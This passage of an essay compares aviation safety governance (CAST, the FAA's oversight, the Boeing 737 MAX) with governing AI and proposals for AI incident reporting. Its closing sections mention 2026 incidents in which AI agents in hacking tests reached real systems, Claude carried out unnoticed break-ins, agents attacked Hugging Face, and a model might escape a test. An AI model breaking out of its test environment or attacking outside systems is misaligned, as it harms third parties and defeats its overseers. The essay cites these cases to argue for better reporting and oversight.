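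The accident records still show a large fall in fatal accidents. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) put the fall in the fatal accident rate, the measure used in the original goal, at about 65%. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 13.9 full planeloads lost over 23 years. NTSB figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation show 71 fatal accidents in the 18 years to 2000 and 23 in the next 17.

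| Measure | Periods compared | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident rate | Ten years to September 2007 | About 65% |
| Risk removed by CAST's projects, as modelled | To September 2007 | 73% |
| Fatality risk, as the FAA reports it | 1998 to 2008 | 83% |
| Full planeloads lost per year | 1987–2000 and 2000–2022 | 81% |
| Fatal accidents per year | 1983–2000 and 2001–2017 | 66% |

The two yearly comparisons do not adjust for changes in traffic. The FAA's ten-year period also ended before a commuter airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, so it excludes the 50 deaths from that crash.

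The choice of measure matters. In *Measure for Measure* (2007), the statistician Arnold Barnett notes that experts disagree on how best to measure the risk of flying. The FAA missed its target for the fatal accident rate in 2006, according to FlightGlobal, and the agency's *FY09 Portfolio of Goals* shows that it replaced that measure in fiscal 2008. The old measure had a real flaw, although the timing of the change looks convenient. It counted a mechanic's fatal fall from the door of a parked plane in 2007 as one fatal accident, the same as a crash that killed everyone on board.

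CAST's share of the fall is harder to establish. The FAA credits CAST along with "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Worldwide, the risk of dying on a flight has halved about every decade since the late 1960s, according to MIT News. If American flying had followed that trend, its risk would have fallen by about 50% between 1998 and 2008, rather than by 83%. However, the death risk on American domestic jets had barely changed in the two decades before CAST, so the global trend may explain less of the fall than this comparison suggests. CAST probably deserves substantial credit for the fall, but not all of it.

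### The law behind voluntary safety work

CAST's first target was planes flying into the ground. Terrain warning systems did much to solve that problem, and here too a rule put them in every airliner. The FAA issued it in 2000 and gave airlines until 2005 to install the systems.

Voluntary work then improved the equipment. Airlines pooled their data on flights into Reno, Nevada, and found that the warnings often sounded when there was no danger, which could lead pilots to ignore them. CAST developed two measures to reduce false alarms. An accident investigator would probably have noticed the problem only after a crash.

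In October 2007, airlines and the FAA set up ASIAS, a permanent system for sharing safety data. By 2018 it received information from airlines that operated 99% of American commercial flights. Much of what the industry knows about ordinary flights comes from the data that feed flight recorders, which the law requires airliners to carry.

Dennis Murphy, an airline pilot, argues that regulation could never have forced airlines to share information on this scale. Murphy has a point, since a company under orders can hand over the minimum and interpret every question narrowly. But the law helped create the trust that sharing depends on. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American legislation lets regulators accept airlines' data without having to act on every possible mistake.

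The FAA also kept the power to revoke an airline's right to operate. Since March 2018, every scheduled US airline has had to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing its own risks. Inspectors check whether an airline has considered the dangers that CAST identified and can increase their scrutiny if it hasn't. This requirement came too late to explain the improvement before 2008, but it now makes voluntary findings harder for airlines to ignore.

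In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) found that industry groups had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. They think similar groups could help govern frontier AI by drawing on developers' expertise and resources without burdening them excessively. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry groups and two are for national regulators, so they do not expect industry to act alone.

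Nuclear power shows why the regulator matters. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares lessons among them. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did too little in response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

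These industry groups worked under favourable conditions. Their members had detailed records of failures, an accident at one company could frighten the customers of all the others, and a regulator could shut down a member that ignored warnings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, although the manufacturer pays them.

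The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. The FAA left much of the assessment of this software to Boeing's authorised staff.

During development, Boeing made the MCAS software far more powerful, allowing it to move the horizontal part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6 and to act at low speeds. A fault in a single sensor could set it off repeatedly. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed time in a simulator.

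A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. MCAS forced the nose down in both crashes, and 346 people died.

Boeing's secrecy does not fully explain why the FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the evidence and the power to ground the plane, but it sent pilots instructions and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

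The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) uses Boeing as an example to argue that AI needs binding rules, because even well-meaning executives take shortcuts when a launch date approaches. Boeing had just agreed to plead guilty to fraud for deceiving the FAA. A judge later rejected the plea deal and, in November 2025, dismissed the case at the government's request.

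The argument is sound but incomplete. Boeing deceived a regulator that already had binding rules and more power than any AI institute has today. A law that gives an agency the final say protects people only if the agency gets the information it needs and acts on it.

Congress changed the certification system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must approve the company employees who check designs on its behalf. The law also forbids managers from interfering with those employees and limits what the FAA may delegate before it has reviewed a new critical design itself. These reforms dealt mainly with design, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, though nobody died.

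Under the White House accord, outside auditors will face similar pressure from the AI developers that pay them, and no regulator like the FAA will review their work.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Incident data.* In the AI incidents of 2026, as in the TWA crash, a warning was not shared with others who could have used it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each had to discover separately that models in hacking tests could reach real systems. If OpenAI had shared its staff's warnings from May, Anthropic might have checked its own tests two months earlier.

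More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, are proposing a shared system for reporting AI agent failures, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The Linux Foundation invited comments on the plan in August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would have four business days to report an incident to the system and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

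Accascina supports the idea but points out that the plan gives no body NASA's role. Governments could join only as observers, without control. He wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with public-interest institutions helping to decide what counts as an incident.

AISI could plausibly take on NASA's role in Britain, because it has technical expertise and no power to punish. But it would have little to offer in return for a report. Pilots who report get immunity from penalties for breaking rules the FAA enforces, but many AI failures break no rule. Justin Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's incidents. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it. AI failures can be much harder to spot, as Claude's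 unnoticed break-ins showed.

Near misses also need a definition. The one in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. It would cover a model that escapes during a test without damaging anything, which the state laws on critical incidents would often miss.

Between 1987 and 2000, two types of accident accounted for about 80% of the fatality risk on US airlines: pilots losing control in flight and pilots flying into the ground. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) could therefore concentrate on a few agreed causes of failure. Some AI failures have equally clear causes, such as an open internet connection or a monitor that nobody switched on, and CAST's method would suit them well.

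Other AI failures are hard to diagnose or fix. OpenAI and METR disagreed at first about what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to achieve, and nobody has a dependable way to remove an unwanted goal from a model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in aviation, and that models change too quickly for pre-release tests to stay current. NASA could study microbursts for seven years because their behaviour did not change, but a seven-year study of today's AI models would finish long after developers had replaced them.

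*Shared commercial interest.* Airlines benefit from one another's safety because passengers who see a crash on the news may avoid flying altogether. CAST estimated that accidents cost the industry about $90 per flight. CAST's members could also share a remedy without giving away what attracted customers to their airline. Pilots have an even stronger interest in safety because their own lives are at risk.

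AI developers share this interest where customers want the protection, and also because one bad incident could bring strict laws for everyone. But details of a near miss may reveal to rivals what an unreleased model can do. CAST could show airlines that $540 million of safety work would pay for itself within a year. Nobody has made a similar calculation for AI safeguards that mainly protect outsiders, and companies may lose money on some of them.
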